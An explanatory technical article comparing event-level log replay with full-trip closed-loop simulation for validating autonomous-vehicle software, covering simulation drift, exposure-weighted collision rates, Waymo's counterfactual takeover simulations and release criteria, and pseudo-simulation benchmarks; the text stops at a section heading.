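# Full-trip closed-loop simulation for validating autonomous vehicles, compared with replaying logged events

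## How replayed events and simulated trips differ

An autonomous vehicle's software turns the readings of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into steering, braking and acceleration. Developers change this software constantly, and they need to know whether a release candidate, a version they are considering for use on the road, drives at least as well as the version it would replace. They can test it on public roads with a safety driver who takes over when something goes wrong, but this is slow and expensive. Crashes are so rare that a vehicle would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it is as safe as a human driver, according to *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019). Two versions also cannot meet exactly the same situation on the road, which *SimNet* (Bergamini,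 Ye and colleagues, 2021) gives as another reason to test in simulation.

In a simulation, the driving software controls a virtual vehicle in virtual traffic. Most such tests reproduce a few seconds of recorded traffic around a single event, such as a car cutting in. In trip-level simulation, the software instead drives from a start point to a destination through traffic that a model generates along the way. Whole trips yield numbers similar to those developers care about, such as collisions per million miles or minutes per journey. Whether a number measured in a simulated city predicts the number on the road depends on how the simulation works.

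### From a recorded drive to a test

The usual raw material is a log, the recorded sensor data and tracked movements from a real drive. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021), a post by a company that sells simulation tools, describes a typical case. A test vehicle approaches the end of a traffic jam at high speed, and the safety driver brakes. Engineers want to know what went wrong and whether the car would have stopped by itself.

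Engineers can first replay the log in open loop, where the vehicle stays on its recorded path and the software's outputs do not change what it receives next. This lets them grade the parts that detect other road users and locate the vehicle on the map, by comparing those outputs with hand-made labels. Open-loop replay cannot show whether the driver needed to intervene, because the recorded car brakes when the driver braked, even if the new software would have kept going.

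To estimate how a recorded drive would have continued under different control, engineers rerun it in a closed loop, which is called counterfactual simulation. The public benchmark nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024), shows the usual cycle. The planner, the part of the software that chooses path and speed, receives the map and the positions of nearby road users and returns a trajectory. A controller converts the trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of vehicle motion computes where the ego vehicle (the vehicle driven by the software under test) will be a fraction of a second later. The simulator then updates the other road users, or agents, and the planner receives the new scene. In Applied Intuition's example, the ego vehicle crashed when engineers reran the event this way, so the driver had been right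 to brake.

After engineers fix the fault, they keep the test and rerun it after later software changes. Over the years, a company collects a large library of event-level tests, each covering one recorded or designed event and usually lasting about ten seconds.

Planners can rank differently in closed-loop simulation than in open-loop replay. Karnchanachari and colleagues compared UrbanDriver, a planner that learned by imitating human drivers, with a rule-based planner that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance from the car ahead. In open loop, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 and the rule-based planner 0.30. In closed loop, with the same replayed traffic, UrbanDriver scored 0.68 and the rule-based planner 0.73. Only the rankings can be compared between the two tests, because the open-loop score measures closeness to the human's path and the closed-loop score measures factors such as collisions,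 progress and comfort. The ranking changed because a planner's errors move the vehicle only in closed loop, where small errors take a learned planner into positions that its training data did not contain.

Companies do not use "open loop" and "replay" consistently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) equates "simply replaying recorded data" with open-loop simulation, and objects that the surrounding traffic does not respond to what the vehicle does. That objection applies equally to closed-loop replay, in which the ego vehicle moves freely among agents that do not react. *MIXSIM* (Suo, Wong and colleagues, 2023) said that the industry relied largely on "non-reactive open-loop replay", a phrase that combines non-reactive traffic with open-loop operation. Applied Intuition sells tools for both open-loop and closed-loop replay. Readers who see "open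 loop" in a company's publication therefore have to check whether the ego vehicle was fixed to its recorded path or only the traffic was.

### Length, scene and agents

In a closed-loop test, developers must still choose how long the test runs, whether the scene comes from a log or a model, and whether the agents react. These choices are largely independent.

nuPlan offers the same logged scenes with two kinds of traffic. In one mode every agent repeats its recorded movements. In the other, vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds and then follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and from the distance and speed of the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat the log in both modes, since Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model. Suo and colleagues go further in the same direction. Their system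 infers from the log which route each vehicle took, for instance down an off-ramp, and a learned driving model then follows that route while responding to the ego vehicle.

A generated scene can be short. Bergamini and colleagues' simulator can generate a starting scene for any permitted place on the map, but they ran their evaluations for five seconds. By contrast, Waymo's SimulationCity and its research model SceneDiffuser++ simulate whole trips.

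| Kind of test | Ego vehicle | Scene | Agents | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | Fixed to recorded path | Log | Repeat the log | Any length recorded |
| Closed-loop replay | Driven by the software | Log | Repeat the log | Seconds |
| Reactive re-simulation | Driven by the software | Log | React | Seconds |
| Short generated episode | Driven by the software | Generated | React | Seconds |
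| Trip-level simulation | Driven by the software | Generated, sometimes from a logged start | React | Minutes |

The empty combination is a long closed-loop replay. Nothing prevents a developer from running one, but its results soon lose their meaning.

### Simulation drift

For example, a log might show the recording vehicle travelling at a steady 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with another car 12 metres behind it at the same speed. In the replay, the release candidate drives the ego vehicle along the same stretch at 12 metres per second. The car behind repeats its recorded movements, so the gap shrinks by 3 metres every second. After 4 seconds, when the ego vehicle has travelled 48 metres instead of the recorded 60, the replayed car hits it from behind.

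No real driver would have caused this collision. A driver who did nothing for one second and then braked gently, at 1 metre per second squared, would have matched the ego vehicle's speed with 4.5 metres to spare. The collision results from simulation drift, the loss of realism that grows as the simulated ego vehicle moves away from the logged vehicle's position.

The time to such a collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed, so replay suits short tests better than long ones. If the release candidate were 1 metre per second slower, the false collision would come after 12 seconds, when most event-level tests have ended. If it were 0.2 metres per second slower, the collision would come after a minute. Over a twenty-minute drive, almost any lasting difference in speed leads to a crash with the car behind.

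Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much of this error replay produces. They ran four learned planners in scenes reconstructed from logs, once with replayed vehicles and once with reactive vehicles, which keep to their recorded path and speed until something blocks them, then brake. Across 656 paired episodes, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 with replayed vehicles to 9 with reactive ones. Of the 195, 98% were rear-end collisions and only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle, so emergency stops explain few of them. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139. Li and colleagues state in their abstract that replay under-counts such collisions, but their 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, which includes zero. They also did not test whether their reactive vehicles brake as real drivers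 do.

Discarding every replay collision in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind would hide some real planner faults. In an experiment by Bergamini and colleagues, an imitation-trained planner had 60 rear collisions in replay and 2 among reactive agents. They found that some were false alarms of the kind just described. In others, the ego vehicle had stayed put at a green light and the car behind had driven into it. The failure to move was a real fault, even though the resulting collision was unrealistic.

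Replay also hid how common this fault was. Bergamini and colleagues counted 32 cases of undue passiveness in replay and 124 with reactive agents. The planner had learned to start moving when the cars around it did. In a replay, those cars always start on time because they did so in the log, and the ego vehicle goes with them. Reactive agents wait behind a stationary ego vehicle while it waits for them. Some of the 124 cases may be due as much to the simulated traffic as to the planner, though, because Bergamini and colleagues also trained the simulated agents by imitation and found the same weakness in them.

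Reactive agents also introduce errors. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six learned traffic models on 2,636 scenes in which the ego vehicle departs from the log by changing its speed, lateral position or direction. With replayed agents, 83% of the scenes contained a collision. Zhang and colleagues selected scenes in which the departure would create a conflict, so this figure doesn't estimate how often replay fails in general. Replayed agents caused 0.98 collisions with the ego vehicle per scene, compared with 0.14 for agents controlled by the best learned model. When that model also controlled the ego vehicle, the figure fell to 0.01. Learned agents therefore cope well with an ego vehicle that behaves as their model expects, but considerably worse with an independent one, which is the case that matters for testing.

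Drift also affects sensor data. If the driving software takes in raw camera images, the simulator has to render the street from positions where no camera recorded it. Li and colleagues checked how far the ego vehicle could move sideways before a planner's ability to detect other road users fell below 90% of its level on the recorded path. The limit was 2 metres for one planner and 3 metres for another. With these limits and one on the vehicle's heading, they could trust 78% of all simulated steps.

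False collisions make the software look worse than it is, but drift can also make it look better. Suppose the logged vehicle drove straight through an intersection and the release candidate turns right. The log contains only the road users that the recording vehicle's sensors picked up, so the street around the corner has no traffic or pedestrians, and its traffic lights have no recorded state. The ego vehicle drives along it without incident and passes the test. *SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) mentions this case as one reason a simulator of whole trips must create new agents as the ego vehicle advances, remove those it leaves behind and operate the traffic lights.

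This second error is more troublesome for estimating rates. Engineers usually investigate collisions and can recognise false ones, but nobody investigates an uneventful drive down an empty street, and its distance still counts in the denominator of every per-mile rate.

### Exposure and the chance of a bad outcome

The comparison between event-level tests and trips rests on a piece of arithmetic. Divide driving into kinds of situation: unprotected left turns, cut-ins, pedestrians at crossings and so on. For each kind *k*, let *e*ₖ be the exposure, here the number of times per mile that the vehicle meets such a situation, and *p*ₖ the chance that the situation ends badly. The rate of bad events per mile is then

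R = Σₖ *e*ₖ × *p*ₖ

Feng and colleagues write the accident rate in the same form, multiplying how often each scenario occurs on the road by the chance of an accident in it and summing over all scenarios. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead defines exposure as the expected number of encounters per hour of driving. To obtain it, analysts tag activities such as braking and lane changes in recorded data and count the combinations that make up each kind of situation. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds crash severity as a third factor.

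An event-level test measures *p*ₖ, but the exposure has to come from somewhere else, normally from logs. The procedure in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) treats exposure as an external input, stored in the database alongside each test scenario. Similarly, exposure in the formula of Feng and colleagues depends on the scenario and on operating conditions such as road type and weather, with no term for the vehicle under test. Assuming that exposure doesn't depend on the vehicle is fair when other people cause the situation, as when a driver runs a red light, but the assumption fails when the vehicle's software determines how often the situation arises.

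For example, on 3 June 2022 a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, braked in the middle of an unprotected left turn, and a speeding oncoming car hit it. An unprotected left turn is made on a solid green light that serves all traffic, so the turning car must find a gap in the oncoming stream (Euronews, 2022). According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), this was the only incident of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. That is about 8 per million, although a single event is compatible with anything from roughly 0.2 to 45 per million. Cruise first disabled these turns across its fleet, which cut *e*ₖ to zero but did not change *p*ₖ. On 6 July it released new software with better predictions of other road users, which was meant to lower *p*ₖ, and then gradually reintroduced the turns.

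A less drastic, hypothetical release chooses routes with half as many unprotected left turns as its predecessor but performs each turn in exactly the same way.

| | Old release | New release, event-level estimate | New release, as it drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected left turns per mile | 0.2 | 0.2 (from old logs) | 0.1 |
| Collisions per million such turns | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Collisions in these turns per million miles | 2 | 2 | 1 |
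| All other collisions per million miles | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total per million miles | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Event-level tests that replay the logged turns show the same risk in each one, so they miss the one-fifth fall in the true collision rate that comes from making fewer left turns. Avoiding left turns also leads to detours, where the vehicle may meet more pedestrians at crossings. If other collisions rise from 3 to 3.3 per million miles and the average trip grows from 5 miles to 5.5, the overall collision rate falls by 14% per mile but only about 5% per trip. A simulation of whole trips can capture all of these changes because the number of turns, the length of the route and the encounters along it depend on how the software drives.

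A developer does not need simulated traffic to correct the exposure to left turns, because a route planner can count them and an analyst can put the corrected figure into the sum. The correction is much harder for situations that arise from driving style. A vehicle that leaves a long gap to the car in front encourages other drivers to cut in, and how many do so depends on how they react to the gap. An analyst cannot get that number from an old log recorded with a different gap.

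The freedom to change exposure also introduces a source of error. A log records oncoming cars that were actually on the street, and an analyst can count them, but the oncoming cars in a simulated trip come from a traffic model. If that model generates half as many as the real street has, left turns will look safer than they are, and the error will carry into the rate per mile.

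## Waymo's predicted collision rates from re-simulated logs

A developer can avoid the errors of generated traffic by taking the traffic from real drives and simulating as little as possible. In October 2020, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described two ways of doing this, which Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) call "simulated deployments" in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. Waymo had by then driven 74,000 miles without anyone at the wheel. Each simulated deployment estimates how one software version would perform if Waymo put it on the road without a safety driver, in a given area and under given conditions. The estimate covers collisions, uncompleted trips and breaches of traffic rules.

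### Old logs and supervised driving

One way to predict collision rates is to re-simulate old logs with the software version under test controlling the ego vehicle. Individual developers can do this, and it scales well. By 2020, Waymo was simulating millions of miles a day across its simulated deployments and scenario tests. Waymo also drives real cars on a closed course to check the simulated car, for example to confirm that both slow down equally when they brake hard.

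The other way is supervised driving, in which the version under test drives on public roads with a safety driver, and engineers simulate only what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Webb and colleagues consider this method highly credible because the software actually drove nearly all of the distance.

Supervised driving also captures changes in exposure, because the version being tested chooses its own lanes, gaps and turns. Re-simulating old logs would not show the benefit of making fewer left turns, for example.

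Simulation drift is also a smaller problem in supervised driving, because each simulation lasts only seconds. Webb and colleagues model the reactions of other road users in both methods, but the result depends more on those models as the ego vehicle departs further from the log. Waymo uses both methods because re-simulation can be run at a larger scale, while results from supervised driving are more credible.

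### From a takeover to a collision rate

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, use a hypothetical case to explain the simulation after a takeover. A Waymo car, with another car following it, approaches a crosswalk and begins to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and returns to the earlier speed.

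The simulation starts at the takeover. Engineers give the driving software the car's recorded position, orientation, speed, acceleration and sensor data, and compute how the car would have moved under the software's control. In this case it would have slowed considerably before driving on.

Next, the engineers check whether the simulated car would have overlapped at any moment with another road user in the log. In this example, the following car's recorded path runs through the back of the simulated Waymo car, which is the same false rear-end collision that ordinary replay produces.

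Where such an overlap appears, the engineers replace the other road user's recorded movements after the takeover with a model of how people avoid collisions. The modelled driver responds to the car ahead slowing after a delay, and brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo has separate models for truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different triggers, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstacle. It calibrated the models on recorded human collisions and near collisions.

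If the paths still meet, the event counts as a simulated contact. Engineers estimate its severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car hit, using methods they developed from national crash databases. The predicted rate is then

(contacts on the road + simulated contacts after takeovers) ÷ miles driven

For their published results, Schwall and colleagues simulated each takeover with the software that was in the car at the time. Engineers had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve Waymo's newest version, so that version would have performed better in these simulations than in new situations. Any re-simulation of old logs can have the same bias. Waymo adds takeovers to a library of test scenarios, and over time its software comes to fit those scenarios.

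### The Phoenix data

Schwall and colleagues applied the method to driving in eastern metropolitan Phoenix, Arizona, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. Their data cover 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. They counted every contact, however slight, including when a pedestrian walked into a stationary car.

Waymo's vehicles had 20 contacts on the road. Simulations of what would have happened without the safety drivers' takeovers produced another 27 contacts, and more than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in simulation. In two of the 20 road contacts, the safety driver had taken over before the contact, and the simulation showed a somewhat worse collision. Schwall and colleagues counted these two as simulated, which made 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

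The 47 contacts come to about 7.6 per million miles. Counting only the 20 that actually happened on the road would give 3.2, less than half that rate.

Schwall and colleagues graded severity from S0, where they expected no injury, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. They placed 30 contacts in S0 and 17 in S1, where the chance of at least a minor injury is 10% or more. Eight of the 17 were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. No contact reached S2 or S3, but 6.1 million miles are too few to establish the rate of such collisions, which could still be as high as one per two million miles. Simulation supplied 16 of the 30 S0 contacts and 13 of the 17 S1 contacts, so the estimate depends more on modelling for the more serious contacts.

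| Type of contact | On the road | Simulated | Airbag-level (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Angled (crossing or turning vehicles) | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the Waymo car | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Other vehicle reverses into the Waymo car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 | 8 |

The collisions that happened on the road differ in type as well as number from those that happened only in simulation. In 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. But a safety driver can brake for a car that pulls out at an intersection, which probably explains why 14 of the 15 angled collisions happened only in simulation. Anyone judging the software by its road record alone would have concluded that its main problem was being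 hit from behind.

In four of the angled collisions, the Waymo car slowed for a right turn with its indicator on, and a car behind tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time, but in simulation the software made the turn and the two cars collided. In the most severe event in the data, also simulated, an oncoming car turned left across the Waymo car's path without the right of way. The software braked and slowed the car by 12 mph before the impact, whose severity was close to the boundary between S1 and S2.

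*New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, a commentary on the release, estimated that a good human driver would have 40 to 60 contacts over the same distance, most of them small dings. Waymo's total of 47 falls within that range, so the commentary bases its case for superhuman safety on fault, and it blames Waymo for none of the events. Schwall and colleagues make the more guarded claim that another road user committed a traffic violation or other error in "nearly all" of the events.

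Schwall and colleagues also caution against comparing their total with police or insurance records, which leave out most minor contacts. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, had estimated that 60% of crashes with only property damage are not reported to the police, and its estimate did not include contacts without damage. Schwall and colleagues found that their rates compared favourably with those from studies that record ordinary people's driving, but they gave no figures and said valid comparisons of this kind are very hard to make.

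### How other drivers react

The simulated contacts depend heavily on how quickly the modelled road users respond. Suppose the Waymo car and the car behind it both travel at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and the Waymo car brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The driver behind brakes equally hard after a delay, and every tenth of a second of delay uses up 1.5 metres of the gap. If the driver responds in 0.9 seconds, the second car stops 1.5 metres behind the Waymo car, but if the response takes 1.1 seconds, it hits the Waymo car at about 3.5 metres per second (8 mph).

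People's response times vary, even in identical situations. For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used models that always respond the same way to the same situation, so each takeover counts as either one contact or none. If the modelled driver in the example responds in 0.9 seconds, the event counts as no contact. But if 30% of real drivers need more than one second, ten such events would produce three contacts on average, and the total would include none of them. A model that assigned each event a probability of contact would include them. Schwall and colleagues mention this as a possible improvement, and Webb and colleagues report that Waymo already used both kinds of model in 2020.

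The order of the steps also lowers the predicted collision rate. Engineers use the reaction models only when the simulated car overlaps with another road user's recorded path, so the models can rule out a suspected collision but cannot add a new one. In the log, the other driver was responding to the safety driver's manoeuvre. The other driver might have responded worse to the software's manoeuvre, or might have been looking at a phone when it happened.

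Even a small error of this kind could matter, because fewer than one in a thousand takeovers led to a simulated contact. If one in a thousand of the apparently harmless takeovers would really have ended in contact, the total would at least double. Many takeovers probably happen with nobody nearby, so the true error may be much smaller, but it cannot be calculated from the published figures.

The simulations may also have overcounted collisions, because a real driver might have reacted sooner than the modelled one and avoided some of the 29 simulated contacts. In the head-on case, a car was driving the wrong way at night in the Waymo car's lane. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car struck it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would have done nothing to avoid the crash. This assumption is reasonable, but one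 of the eight airbag-level collisions is counted only because of it.

Waymo (2022) explained that no single response time fits all situations, because people react quickly when a car ahead suddenly brakes hard but more slowly when a danger develops gradually. Response time should therefore be measured from the moment the driver is surprised. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model of how people avoid collisions, which it developed with the Delft University of Technology. ReD represents a careful, competent driver, and Waymo uses it as a standard for its own software. Such a model is better suited to serving as a benchmark than to simulating the surrounding traffic, where inattentive drivers matter most.

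Schwall and colleagues also left out what happens after the first impact, when a car may be pushed into another lane and hit again. They considered this a small omission because the first impact was the only one, or at least as severe as any later one, in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles in comparable areas and in 95% of the fatal ones.

### New software and old miles

The main drawback of supervised driving is that every new version starts with no miles. Suppose a release candidate drives 100,000 miles with safety drivers before Waymo decides whether to release it. At the Phoenix rates, it would average 0.8 contacts of any kind and 0.13 airbag-level collisions. The chance of seeing no airbag-level collision would be 88%. For a version with twice the collision rate, it would still be 77%, so a clean record would give Waymo little evidence about the candidate's safety.

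Waymo therefore also uses data from earlier versions of its software. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) write in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* that Waymo combines test data for the release candidate with data from versions already in service, as long as their behaviour is still relevant. This greatly increases the number of miles, but the estimate then partly describes software that Waymo is about to replace. If an update changes how the car merges, for instance, miles driven before the update become poor evidence about merging, though they are still good evidence about how the car handles red lights. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of data affects how much confidence a prediction deserves, and that the right mix depends on how much the software has changed.

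### The twelve release criteria

The predicted collision rate is now the fifth of twelve criteria that Waymo applies before deploying a release. Waymo conducts this review before making safety-relevant software updates, expanding into new areas or introducing new vehicle models, according to its June 2025 post *Safe to Deploy*.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
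| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, against a reference driver |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, against a human benchmark |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded vehicles |
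| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and on the road |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Coverage of, and performance in, scenarios that could cause serious injury |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
| 11. Risk management | Whether known risks are resolved on time |
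| 12. Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet and the ability to suspend service |

For criterion 5, Waymo combines observed collisions with counterfactually simulated collisions and near collisions, from both testing and past service. It compares the resulting rate per million miles at each severity level with a human rate it has adjusted to be comparable. Reviewers also consider how certain the difference is, whether the release is worse than earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

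Including near collisions is a change from the 2020 data, which counted only contacts. Near collisions are more common than collisions, so they provide more evidence from the same number of miles. They can improve a predicted rate only if Waymo knows how often such an event would end in a collision, and Favarò and colleagues do not publish the formula.

Waymo also has to find these events. It wrote in August 2026 that an AI system called the Critic now reviews the millions of miles its fleet drives each week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles. The Critic searches for poor driving in general, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, and engineers handle the most complex cases.

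Waymo sets targets for the criteria before each review, but Favarò and colleagues do not publish them. Outsiders cannot tell how far below the human rate a release has to be, or how much worse than the previous release it could be and still be acceptable to Waymo. Waymo does not treat any single criterion as sufficient or combine the twelve results into one score. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet calculate a single total for risks as different as a cyberattack and a misjudged left turn.

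People make the final judgement on a release. The owner of each method writes a report on it. A committee of senior managers considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, then makes the decision. A release with a good predicted collision rate can still be rejected, and single events have blocked entire deployments.

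The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It may exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more miles in one city than in another. A mileage cap helps when the predicted collision rate is uncertain, because the expected number of collisions is the rate multiplied by the distance. If reviewers thought a release could have as many as 3 airbag-level collisions per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles would limit the expected number to 0.3 while the company collected road data.

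After deployment, Waymo compares the fleet's record with its predictions. In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues (2023) examined the first million miles without a driver, in parts of Arizona and California. They found no reported injuries and two collisions comparable to those in a national database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. The closest measure in the Phoenix data is airbag-level contacts, at 1.3 per million miles, but it is defined differently and comes from driving in different places with different software. Even if the definitions, places and software had been the same, two collisions in a million miles would be compatible with any true rate from about 0.2 to 7 per million.

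## The case for short tests: pseudo-simulation, collision avoidance tests and short routes

It takes millions of miles to establish a collision rate, and every new release starts again from almost none. Short tests measure only how the software handles a particular situation once it arises. Developers can repeat each test exactly and run thousands at once. If a test also stays close to a log, its result depends very little on a traffic model.

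### Pseudo-simulation

The public benchmark NAVSIM gives a planner real camera images from a log and grades the four-second path the planner returns. In the first version, from 2024, the planner planned once per scene and the other road users repeated their logged movements. This made the test fast, but every test began where a human driver had put the car, so a planner that could not recover from its own small errors could still score well.

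Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage that starts the planner from slightly wrong positions. Before testing any planner, they build a 3D model of each recorded scene with Gaussian splatting and choose positions around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds. Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and can draw it from new viewpoints. The positions are spaced every 0.5 metres to the side, up to 2 metres each way, and every 5 metres along the road, over the whole distance the car could physically have covered. Each position gets a plausible heading and recent motion from a similar human drive. They remove positions that already break a traffic rule, which leaves an average of 12 views per scene.

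During the test, the planner first receives the real images and plans four seconds of driving. A simple model of vehicle motion carries out the plan, while nearby cars react according to the Intelligent Driver Model. The planner then plans another four seconds from each prepared view. Each plan's score is a weighted average of progress, safety margin, lane keeping and comfort, multiplied by the results of checks for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. A planner is not penalized for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in that scene.

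The prepared views count more the closer they are to where the planner would have ended up. If *d*ᵢ is the distance from view *i* to the end of the first plan, the weight of that view is

*w*ᵢ = exp(−*d*ᵢ² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1

Cao and colleagues scale the weights to add up to one, use them to average the second-stage scores, and multiply the result by the first-stage score. Suppose the views are half a metre apart in a line running left to right, and the first plan ends 0.1 metres to the left of one of them. If distances are in metres, the nearest view gets 60% of the weight, the next two get 28% and 10%, and the rest share about 1%. The weights still add up to one when a plan ends far from every view, so the approximation is worst for the planners that stray furthest from the views.

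Cao and colleagues checked the method against closed-loop simulation in nuPlan, using 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. The closed-loop runs lasted eight seconds and had reactive traffic. Pseudo-simulation scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop scores, compared with 0.83 for the best single-stage test. Squaring these correlations shows that pseudo-simulation accounts for about 80% of the variation in the planners' closed-loop scores, and the single-stage test for about 70%.

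Pseudo-simulation takes much less computation than closed-loop simulation. An eight-second closed-loop run calls the planner 80 times, and each call has to wait for the one before. Pseudo-simulation needs 13 calls per scene, and the 12 in the second stage can run in parallel. With only about three prepared views per scene, the correlation stayed above 0.85. Preparing a scene takes one to two hours of computation, but a developer does this once and can then test any number of planners on it.

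The rendered images do not seem to distort the results much. When Cao and colleagues tested a planner trained only on real images, it scored 62.3 on real first-stage views, 61.0 on rendered copies of the same views and 44.2 on the displaced ones. Rendering therefore accounts for about one point of the drop and displacement for most of the rest. But some of the displaced positions are harder to drive from. A rule-based planner that received exact positions instead of images did worse from them too, and its score for staying on the road fell from 98.8 to 90.6.

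Cao and colleagues compare their scores with results from another short simulation, and do not claim that the scores predict performance on the road. The correlation of 0.89 shows that two four-second plans are a good substitute for eight seconds of closed-loop driving, but it gives no information about longer drives.

### Runs longer than the plan

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 421 scenes from NAVSIM's hardest test set in a simulator and had planners drive for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. Open-loop scores predicted closed-loop scores reasonably well at 4 seconds, the length of a single plan, but the correlation fell quickly in longer runs.

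Open-loop scores can be misleading, because a planner that does better on them can do worse in closed-loop driving. DiffusionDriveV2, a version of the planner DiffusionDrive with additional training by reinforcement learning, has better open-loop scores on NAVSIM than the original. But in eight seconds of closed-loop driving among replayed traffic, it scored 29.8 out of 100 and the original scored 43.3. With reactive traffic, the scores were 31.9 and 45.3.

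The closed-loop score multiplies the share of the route completed by the quality of the driving. In replayed traffic, DiffusionDriveV2 completed 46% of the route on average and DiffusionDrive 61%. Their quality scores were closer, at 62 and 70, so most of the gap in closed-loop score came from route completion. A developer choosing between the two by open-loop score would have picked DiffusionDriveV2, which completed less of the route.

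The experiment is limited evidence against pseudo-simulation for two reasons. First, Zhao and colleagues' open-loop score grades plans made along the recorded path, without the displaced views that Cao and colleagues added, and neither team measured how well pseudo-simulation predicts a 16-second run. Second, BridgeSim renders its images with a game engine, while most of the planners had trained on photographs. However, Zhao and colleagues corrected most of the resulting loss in perception, and planners still failed in closed loop.

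Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, got a more favourable result. They collected published scores for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with routes of about 150 metres. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. SafeDrive was the main exception. It had the best collision score of the eight and came third on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive.

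Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays compound. A planner that drives slightly too slowly can miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind and eventually run out of time. This is plausible for a drive of several minutes, but their data provide little evidence for it. A car covers a 150-metre route in 18 seconds at 30 km/h, and the Bench2Drive scores they compared leave out the penalty for slow driving. Testing the idea would require longer routes.

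### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Pseudo-simulation starts from ordinary recorded driving, in which serious conflicts are rare. Waymo's collision avoidance tests, the fourth of its twelve release criteria, consist entirely of conflicts in which another road user does something surprising and the Waymo car has to brake or swerve urgently. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how Waymo used the method before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

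Engineers begin by listing combinations of road users, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, and signs or signals. They discard combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, such as two oncoming cars that both turn right. They then compare the list with crash databases, dashcam footage and studies that record ordinary drivers, to make sure it includes every known type of crash. The same data supply realistic speeds and accelerations. Finally, they add complications such as a steep hill, a low sun or a parked truck that hides a pedestrian.

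A new city requires new tests. Waymo found that scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in ten seconds were 50 times more likely in San Francisco than in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, where its driverless service already ran. Its engineers therefore added tests in which one person suddenly leaves a crowd and steps in front of the car.

Most of the tests begin on a closed course. Drivers act out the conflict with a safe margin while the Waymo car's sensors record it. Engineers then change the other vehicle's position or speed in simulation so that a collision becomes likely. This gives the software real sensor data from a conflict too dangerous to stage. Waymo uses mannequins for some of the riskier scenes and fully synthetic simulations for others, such as those at high speed. The set for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian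 or cyclist.

#### The attentive driver as a benchmark

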